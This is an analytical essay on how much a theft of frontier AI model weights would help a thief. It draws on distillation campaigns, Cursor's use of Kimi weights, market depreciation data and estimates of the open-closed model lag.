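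To meet that threshold, AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. METR had investigated Anthropic with deep access to the company. After reading METR's public report, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

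*AI 2027* assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so doubling overall progress takes a research multiplier of 3. Agent-2 has that multiplier when China steals it, though it is well below the multipliers of 10 and 25 elsewhere in the scenario. If Cotra is right and the two measures are comparable, a theft from Anthropic in late 2026 would already resemble the one in the scenario. It would still fall short of Banerjee's fivefold example, and the thief would get the full benefit only with matching computing power.

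### A slope instead of a line

The evidence from 2026 suggests that theft would become decisive gradually rather than on a particular day. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If so, AI may take over coding long before it can decide which research is worth doing, and the final steps to automation could be slow.

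OpenAI's data fit this, since its agents did little planning. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. Organisational change may also matter less in an AI company, whose staff can adopt a new model within days, than in a hospital or a ministry.

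With a gradual slope instead of a critical threshold, any single theft would be less decisive, but it would also be harder to say which models' theft a lab could tolerate. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that stealing even Agent-1 would make China's research nearly 50% faster. Each theft would give the thief whatever speed-up the model provides and gradually weaken the case for a second chance.

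A lab would also find it hard to know how close it was to the threshold. Clymer and colleagues think that growing automation is unlikely to take developers by surprise, and recommend tracking signs such as how much code AI writes and how long a task it can finish. But estimates from 2026 leave room for doubt. Anthropic's staff put their gain from Mythos at 4x, while Redwood put it at about 1.55x. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, estimates that the part of the coding speed-up above 1x doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, going from 1.55x to 4x takes about a year. People who disagree this much about the current gain could therefore disagree by a year about when the threshold will arrive, which is as long as Dean allows for reaching SL5.

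### What an uncertain date implies

Forecasts of when AI will reach the threshold vary considerably. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year when it was published, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later that year, one of his colleagues estimated a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, provided that nobody slowed AI down for non-technical reasons.

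This uncertainty weakens the claim that a theft today would be decisive. If the threshold is ten years away, a model stolen in 2026 will be obsolete long before then, and the lab will have had plenty of time to fix its security.

Uncertainty about the threshold's date gives a lab reason to start security repairs sooner. Suppose that noticing a theft and repairing security take 13 months, and that the threshold is most likely three years away. A lab that knew the date to within six months could safely put off the work for more than a year. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the threshold arrives within 13 months, the lab runs that risk even if it starts today, and every month of delay adds to it. Starting too early slows research and costs money, but a rival may end up with a model that can build its own successors if the lab starts too late.

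The thief also has to guess when the threshold will come. If Banerjee is right that attackers may get only one chance, a patient intelligence service would save its attempt for a model near the threshold. The first theft would then be decisive, and the lab would have no earlier loss to learn from. But waiting is risky, since the lab may improve its security in the meantime. In *AI 2027* Russia waits too long and gets nothing. A government that can't predict the timing therefore has a reason to steal early, and a lab that detected that theft might be warned before the threshold.

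## The case that stolen weights speed up the thief's own development

A stolen model can help a thief build better ones even if it can't do research by itself. Developers often use one model to make another, and they keep what they build after the first model is out of date. On this view, the lasting gain from a theft is a head start, measured by how many months further along the thief's own models are than they would have been without the theft.

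Suppose a rival is nine months behind a lab when it steals the lab's best model. Two years later, nobody would bother to run the stolen copy. But if the copy saved the rival three months of work, and the lab and the rival have since advanced at the same speed, the rival's own models trail by six months instead of nine. Even if the lab had repaired its security within a week of the theft, the rival would still be three months closer. This example contradicts the second-chance argument's assumption that a theft doesn't bring the thief's first dangerous model any nearer.

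A head start can also shrink, because the thief would have learned some of the same things anyway from published papers, free models or its own experiments. The case therefore depends on how much the thief can get from the weights that it wouldn't soon have had without them. The thief could train its own model on the stolen model's answers, continue training the stolen model, or study how the lab designed it.

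### The stolen model as a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. To write each word, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and picks one. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can see all of these probabilities at every step, while a customer using a public interface usually sees only the tokens the teacher picked, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely alternatives.

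Suppose the teacher model is continuing the sentence "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 30% and everything else 10%. A thief who has the weights can read these probabilities after running the prompt once. A customer sees only one word per answer, most often "food", and would need roughly 230 answers to the same prompt to estimate the probability of "water" to within about a tenth of its value.

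In symbols, let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ the student's. With the weights, the developer can train the student to minimise

$$-\sum_{v} p(v)\log q(v),$$

which takes in the whole vocabulary. With text alone, the student minimises $-\log q(v)$ for the one token the teacher picked. Averaged over many picks, the second quantity equals the first, so a student that reads enough text is aiming at the same target. It can also carry over what it learns from one sentence to similar ones, so nobody needs 230 answers to every prompt. The full probabilities make each example more informative, but they don't contain anything that unlimited text would lack.

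The probabilities are also awkward to use if the two models divide text into different tokens, because the two sets of probabilities then don't line up. A rival with its own vocabulary would have to convert them or use text instead.

Developers use this kind of access when they have it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, the American company behind a programming tool, made its model answer faster by adding layers that guess several tokens ahead. Cursor trained these layers to match the main model's exact scores for every token because that sped up their training.

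### What distillation through ordinary access has achieved

The closest public evidence on using a stolen model as a teacher comes from companies accused of using American models as teachers without permission. The largest such campaign Anthropic had detected by June 2026 ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million queries to Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 640,000 queries a day, but only about 26 per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary busy customer. In February, Anthropic had accused three other Chinese companies of making a combined 16 million queries, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and just over 150,000 from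 DeepSeek.

These totals are small for AI training. If each answer to Alibaba's alleged queries ran to 1,000 tokens, the campaign yielded about 29 billion tokens, while a GPT-4-level model learns from roughly 10 trillion. The answers can't have replaced the first phase of training, in which a model picks up language and facts. They would be useful in the later rounds, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, because a modest number of good examples can improve those skills considerably.

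Ord's figures imply a ratio $dI/D$ at which generating 29 billion tokens on the thief's own chips would take about 0.3% of the compute used to train a GPT-4-level model. If the answers were ten times longer, it would take about 3%. The compute needed for inference therefore hardly matters to a thief who wants to use the stolen model as a teacher for its own.

The American government made its most detailed accusation in September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and list the models each one used. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it makes development times "significantly shorter".

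Some details in the agencies' account don't fit the release dates well. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after the original R1. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, then disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on June 12, as Freifeld reported. Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The little over five weeks between the two launches is long enough to add examples to the last rounds of training, but much too short to build a frontier model around them. If the agencies are right about K3, the Fable data improved a model that was already nearly finished.

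In its first reply on Kimi K3, available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry complained that American officials had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. It said the officials had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models too. After the September advisory, the ministry again called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter, and none of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's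 *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The ministry's two defences conflict, since one denies that Chinese companies did this and the other says that everyone does. There is better evidence for the second. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for an investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could use the result of one expensive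 query repeatedly.

This evidence doesn't show how much distillation matters to the overall gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the distance to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for Chinese models' rapid progress, in remarks quoted by Just Security. Neither the official's account nor the insiders' deserves much weight, because the official was defending a policy and the insiders were defending their industry. The amounts of data involved fit better with distillation being one factor among several, since the data for the first phase of training has to come from somewhere else.

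### What a thief would have that a distiller lacks

A distiller has to work around the developer's defenses. Companies hide most of a model's intermediate reasoning, so distillers have asked models to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind answers they had already given, according to The Next Web. When a company blocked one route, the distillers' software automatically switched to another. The American agencies recommend that companies also subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would spoil some of the distillers' training data.

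These defences don't work against a thief, who can read the reasoning in full and ask as many questions as its chips allow. A thief can also have the stolen model score every token the student model writes, so the student learns from its own mistakes as well as from the stolen model's examples. A model's weights should therefore be worth at least as much as paid access to the same model, provided the thief has the chips to run it.

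But a distiller can switch to each new model as it comes out, while a thief would have to steal again. The agencies list six versions of Claude that Moonshot used in about a year, from Sonnet 3.7 to Fable 5. A thief who had taken Sonnet 3.7 would have had perfect access to that model, but its competitors would soon have been querying much better ones to train their own. Over a couple of years, a steady supply of imperfect answers from the newest models could be worth more than a complete copy of an old one.

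The benefit also depends on what the rival could get without stealing. If it already distils every model the lab sells, the weights of a released model would add the full output probabilities and the hidden reasoning to data it mostly has. The weights of an unreleased model would let it distil a model it couldn't otherwise query.

### The stolen model as a starting point

A thief can skip the first phase of training altogether by training the stolen model further, rather than using it to teach a student model.

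The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA models gave outsiders an early chance to try this. That March, a group at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and got a passable assistant called Alpaca. Hobbyists soon made many more like it. Alpaca didn't need the leak, since Meta was giving the weights to researchers, but the leak let people Meta had never approved do the same kind of work.

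Alpaca used one company's weights as the starting point and another's model as the teacher, but the combination was further behind the best commercial systems than it first appeared. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters liked the answers, but on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover, the models were hardly better than the ones they started from. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation. Their models were tiny by current standards, and distilled reasoning may carry over better than the chatty answers of 2023. Still, the result suggests that a thief would gain more from building on the weights than from copying the model's answers.

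A much stronger case comes from Cursor, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Cursor first trained the model on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks in realistic settings and training strengthens whatever led to success. On CursorBench, a test made from the work of Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4.

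The improvement was narrower than those figures suggest. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public bug-fixing test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5 (Kimi scored only 65.1% when Cursor tested it with Cursor's own set-up). Cursor had built a model specialized for the kind of work its customers do and hadn't tried to match frontier models at everything.

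Cursor then built a second model on the same Kimi K2.5 weights, described in *Composer 2.5*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding tests at a fraction of their price. One set of weights thus supported two successive products that could compete with the best in their field.

Kimi K2.5 scored lower on CursorBench than Cursor's earlier model, Composer 1.5, which had scored 44.2%, but Cursor chose it for its potential after further training. A thief might likewise build on a stolen model even if the thief's own best model already outperformed it on the tasks the thief cared about. A model can therefore still be useful as a base for further training after it has stopped being competitive as a product.

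Cursor still supplied most of the compute for the models it built on Moonshot's Kimi. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the original model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%. Kimi was probably worth more to Cursor than its share of the compute, though, because Cursor also didn't have to gather trillions of tokens or work out how to train a trillion-weight model without the run failing.

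Cursor had permission to use Kimi. Moonshot congratulated it and described an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. But Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. A company that had stolen the model it built on would have far more reason to remove such references.

Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on answers from GPT-4o. If that is true, some of OpenAI's work passed through a Chinese model into an American product that now competes with OpenAI's own.

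### Weights and the methods behind them

A thief can also study the stolen model's design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weight security, points out that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them. It treats secure weights as a precondition for keeping a lab's methods secret.

However, much of the method, such as how the lab chose and cleaned its data, leaves little trace in the weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and know-how "algorithmic insights". These also include the model's design, the later rounds of training and ways to run a finished model efficiently.

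They see stealing weights as fundamentally different from stealing a research insight. Stolen weights give a thief an ability it can use at once, without doing its own research. An insight gives it nothing to run, but it can apply the insight to every model it trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a new model, but could have improved every model they trained later.

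The potential gain is large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that acquired a year's worth of methods it lacked could train an equally good model with about a third of the compute. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers publish many of these methods and rivals discover others themselves. Insights stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

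An insight is also useless to anyone who lacks the compute, data and engineers to act on it, so a criminal gang would rather have the weights. A rival lab might well prefer the methods, which are harder to guard because an important idea, unlike a trillion weights, can leak in a phone call.

The Composer models show that weights can help a developer make new models even without the methods behind them. Cursor used Kimi's weights as the foundation for two rounds of its own development. But a good training method helps for longer, because it can outlast several models, while any one set of weights becomes outdated as a starting point. The methods are therefore still more valuable to a rival that wants to catch up permanently. Losing both would be worst, because the thief could use the methods to get the most out of the weights.

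### Why copying may leave the thief behind

Anyone who builds on another developer's model inherits the problems of its design. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor built on, sends each token through only a few of its many parts. Tiny numerical differences between the machines that ran the model and those that trained it could send the same token to different parts, which interfered with training, so Cursor had to record each choice and replay it. A thief would have to solve similar problems without help from the people who built the model. By the time Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the compute, as a developer would do if the inherited model had become a constraint.

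Copying can also discourage original work. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distillers can't replicate the full abilities of American models but can produce similar models to sell at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also thought the distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies got better at stopping distillation, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief with stolen weights doesn't depend on continued access, but the stolen model it learns from doesn't improve.

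These are good reasons to doubt that a thief would overtake the lab by copying alone, but weaker reasons to think the head start would be small. If copying saves a company's engineers three months on routine abilities, they can spend those months on something new. A follower can also do harm without taking the lead. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind with the stolen model, which is close enough to make OpenBrain unwilling to pause.

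### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured how many months distillation takes off a rival's lag, or how many more the stolen weights would take off. Both figures are needed to judge how much all this matters. They can't be worked out from the lag alone, because it also depends on chips, talent, data and published research.

Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance fell behind Chinese competitors that did distil, the gap might give a rough idea of how much distillation helps. But ByteDance also differs from them in money, chips and data, so the comparison could easily mislead.

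DeepSeek's case is no clearer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its cheap and competitive 2025 models at least partly to algorithmic innovations, which they say include distillation from reasoning models. The American agencies say its reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distilling American models. Both could be right, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each factor contributed.

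An experiment would give a better estimate of the head start. A lab could train the same student model several times with the same compute: once without a teacher, once on the text that the teacher's customers would see, and once on the teacher's full probabilities and hidden reasoning. It could also use the same amount of compute to train the teacher's own weights further. Dividing the differences in final scores by the pace at which models normally improve would give the head start in months for each method. Frontier labs could do this most easily because they have the weights, the chips and the records of what their customers can see. They might not publish the answer, though, because a thief could also use it to judge how much a theft is worth.

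## How fast a fixed model falls behind

Until a lab runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how stolen weights lose value comes from commercial models. Much like a stolen copy, a released version of a model keeps the same weights while competitors bring out better models.

### How quickly customers leave

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast customers abandon fixed model versions. They studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every major developer's models and lets customers switch models by changing one name in a program. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 using OpenRouter's own figures and pages saved by the Internet Archive. They took prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

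The main sample contains 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable tenth of the models on sale when it launched. Measurement starts four weeks after launch, to exclude the period when customers are still trying out a new model. Twelve weeks later, the median version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and 96% after a year.

GPT-4o followed the usual course, reaching 18% of revenue and then falling in steps as rivals came out, to under 1% a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much faster. It took more than 80% of revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

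Zhang and colleagues estimated where the share lost by these versions went. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, kept the same appeal to customers, so any fall in their combined share had to come from better alternatives. On this assumption, newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how loyal customers are to one developer, and price cuts accounted for almost none of it.

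The four-fifths figure is rough. It rests on 28 versions that were still on sale a year after launch, and it falls to about half if only versions at least a year old count as standing still. But if rivals do take most of the share, a stolen model would keep falling behind even if the lab that lost it paused releases to repair its security. By the same estimates, however, a leading developer that stopped releasing new versions would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

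### Buyers' sensitivity and rivals' progress

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a short formula. A version loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability, multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability:

$$\delta=\theta\,(1-s)\,g.$$

Here $s$ is the version's market share, $\delta$ is the rate at which that share decays, $\theta$ is buyers' sensitivity, and $g$ is the yearly growth in capability. The factor $1-s$ appears because a version can lose customers only to the rest of the market. It has little effect for a typical frontier version, whose share is about 1.6%.

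They measure capability in standard deviations, a unit for how widely the models on sale differ from one another. Their estimate of $\theta$ is 2.74, which means that a version one standard deviation better than an otherwise similar one gets about 15 times its share ($e^{2.74}\approx 15$). The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year. Multiplying gives

$$2.74\times 0.984\times 1.03\approx 2.78.$$

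At that rate, a version keeps $e^{-2.78}$, or about 6%, of its share after a year. A separate calculation that doesn't use $\theta$ or $g$ put the actual rate for the 28 surviving versions at 2.56, which leaves about 8%.

If rivals improved half as fast, the same version would lose about 75% of its share in a year instead of 94%. A stolen copy would therefore become outdated more slowly if AI progress slowed.

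### Why a thief can use the model for longer

OpenRouter customers can pick any model on the market, so they leave when a slightly better one appears. Few thieves have that choice. Zhang and colleagues describe these customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, and expect large companies that have tested a model for a particular system to switch more slowly. A thief whose own best model is much worse than the stolen one has even less reason to switch.

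A model can also lose market share without losing much use. Among the versions still on sale a year after launch, the median version's revenue had fallen by only 8% from its first weeks. Newer models had won nearly all the new business, but OpenRouter's total revenue had grown about twelvefold. A version that drops from 10% to 0.8% of a market earns almost as much as before if the market is twelve times the size.

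The 8% figure is probably too favourable as a guide to the whole industry. It leaves out versions that developers had withdrawn, and OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. If the market had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

How quickly a model falls behind also depends on the job. In programming, where buyers are most sensitive to capability, a frontier version's share of the tokens halved in nine weeks. In role-play it took 29 weeks, and in translation the share didn't fall over the period measured, although the formula predicted that it would halve about every 22 weeks. This was partly because customers kept adopting new versions for translation during most of their first year, which hid the later decline. Measured from each version's peak, the share in translation did fall, at about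 a third of the predicted rate. An intelligence service using a stolen model to translate intercepted messages could therefore be satisfied with it for much longer than a company using it to write software.

So the twelve-week figure applies to a thief who wants to sell access to customers who readily switch models. For any other thief, the stolen model goes out of date when they can get an equally good one by other means, and how soon that happens depends on how far behind they are.

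### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

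Epoch AI arrived at four months using a lenient test. It resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ran from March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese developer surpassed GPT-4. Epoch AI counted two models as equal in this comparison if their scores were within one point. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month average and the four-month figure for open-weight models describe much the same models. The two figures probably differ mostly because of the test and the period.

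As of the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer general estimate. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months when measured by the length of tasks that models can complete.

The most recently measured lags are shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis to compare each major open-weight release with the first public closed model to reach its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Most of the flagship models Raschka named were two to six months behind.

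A government evaluator with private tests found a longer lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report put it about two months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a public bug-fixing test, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a test CAISI had kept private in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test that GLM-5.2's developer could not have trained for.

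Developers can train a model to do well on tests they have seen, and a follower that wants to look close to the frontier has good reason to do so. The longer estimates are therefore probably more relevant to a thief that wants a model for real work. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks no single number shows which abilities the followers have matched. The leading labs are moving into specialised work such as law, accounting and healthcare, where there is little evidence about the gap and followers may find training data harder to get. He also points out that the leaders paid enormous sums for training tasks that followers can later buy at a steep discount, which would help followers catch up without theft.

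It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided recent history into eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The time fell from 8.5 months for the first reasoning models to 4.8 months in the next era, for the first models that were good at acting as agents. But Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in early 2026. A lag in months may also understate the difference in ability when progress is speeding up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3, released in July, was about six months behind. He thought this was fewer months than before, but that more progress now happened in each month.

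### Time already passed and time still needed

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. A theft instead saves the thief the time it would have needed to reach the stolen model's level by its own work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the first quantity the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap.

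Suppose a follower is 8 points behind a leader that gains 2 points a month. The leader passed the follower's present level four months ago. If the follower gains only 1 point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level. The two times are the same only if the leader and the follower improve at the same speed.

In July 2026, Kimi K3's backward-looking gap on the ECI was about five months. That month, scaling01 projected the trend for all the leading Chinese models and estimated that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.AI alone gave a lag of about nine months.

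These projections may have been too long. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. If both comparisons hold, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by November 4, just under seven months after the announcement. The seven-month estimate may be too short, though, because Artificial Analysis had also scored Kimi K3 more favourably than Epoch AI did, placing it only about a month and a half behind on its main index.

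### Models that outsiders can't test

Published lags start from the day a closed model was released or announced, but a thief inside the lab's network could steal it earlier. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before it released Fable 5, the version for general use. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use some version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

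While a lab keeps the best model in existence unreleased, published comparisons leave that model out. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because it can score only models with enough public results, and leading labs don't always release their best ones. The understatement is greatest when a lab thinks a model is too dangerous to release, which is also when a theft would matter most.

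The thief may have unreleased models of its own, however. If an American lab holds its models back for four months and a Chinese rival holds its models back for one, the real gap between them is three months longer than the gap between their released models. The difference in holding times is uncertain, but scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add about a month to the gap. A criminal gang that relies on models it can download has no unreleased ones, so the American lab's full four-month delay adds to the gap between them.

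### Working out the head start

Let $L$ be the months after a model's release in which the thief would have matched it without stealing, $u$ the months by which the theft comes before the release, and $d$ the months the thief needs to put the stolen model to use. The head start when the thief begins to use the model is

$$H=L+u-d.$$

The thief can use the stolen model $u-d$ months before its release. Without the theft, the thief would have had its own equivalent $L$ months after that release. The theft therefore gains the thief $u-d+L$ months.

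Suppose a rival would need seven months after a model's release to match it, but instead steals it three months before the release and takes two months to get it working. Its head start is $7+3-2=8$ months. These numbers are invented, though seven months matches the average lag of Chinese models. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | $L$ | $u$ | $d$ | Head start in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
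| Starting example | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| The rival is closer behind | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The rival is further behind | 11 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| It steals the model on release day | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| It steals the model seven months before release | 7 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| It steals the model six months after release | 7 | −6 | 2 | −1 |
| It needs half a year to get the model working | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

A negative head start means the thief would have had an equally good model of its own before it got the stolen one working. Each month of delay takes a month off the head start, so even a lab that couldn't keep thieves out for good would gain something by delaying them. Releasing the model sooner after training would reduce $u$, but it would also let rivals distil the model and customers misuse it sooner.

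Of the three numbers, $d$ is the least certain. OpenRouter's customers can switch to a new version by changing a name in a program, but half of their eventual switching still took about five and a half weeks because they had to test the new version on their own work. A thief has to set up chips and get an unfamiliar model running on them before it can begin such tests. Two months seems reasonable for a well-equipped rival lab, but a team that had also stolen the original developer's software for running the model might need only days.

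$L$ depends on which other models the thief can use. A thief who took Mythos Preview on February 24 and could otherwise use only open-weight models might have stayed ahead of them until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4. That head start is a little over eight months, minus setup time, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier at release. A thief willing to pay for Fable 5 and accept Anthropic's controls could have had a model about as good as Mythos Preview on June 9, which makes $L$ zero and the head start at most three and a half months.

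The formula gives the head start on the first day of use. If the thief only runs the stolen model, the head start shrinks by a month every month, so the rival in the starting example has none left after eight months. If the thief uses the stolen model to improve its own, part of the gain can last longer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model version, which loses 96% of its value in a year, from the abilities its developer carries into later models. When a release put a developer ahead of the other leading companies, its lead shrank by only about 40–50% a year. This is an imperfect guide to theft, because those developers knew how they had got ahead, which a thief might not, but it suggests that a head start built into the thief's own models could outlast the stolen version by a year or more.

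## Which dangers remain after a model has been surpassed

A head start matters most to a rival company, which wants to be ahead. It matters less to an attacker, because the damage they can do with a stolen model depends on what that model can do, even after better models are released.

In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights are worth less because the next generation of models soon surpasses them. Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that studied weight security, said it depended on what the attacker wanted. He thought the argument was relevant to competition between countries, though a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He rejected the argument for misuse, saying that if a lab's tests showed that a model could help someone do something terrible, he didn't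 much care that the company had a better one a few months later.

The estimate of "years" now looks too long for China, whose developers typically trail American ones by about seven months. It might have been right for a country with no serious AI companies, but such a country can now download models that are only months behind the best ones. Nevo's answer about misuse has held up better.

### What has to change for the danger to pass

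Let $C$ be the ability of the stolen model and $R(t)$ the ability that someone needs at time $t$ to cause a particular harm. The thief can cause the harm for as long as

$$C \ge R(t).$$

This condition doesn't depend on how capable the newest model is, so a better model protects people only if somebody uses it to raise $R$, for example by fixing the software flaws that the stolen model can find. $C$ may rise gradually, because the thief can train the stolen model further, give it better tools or let it reason for longer.

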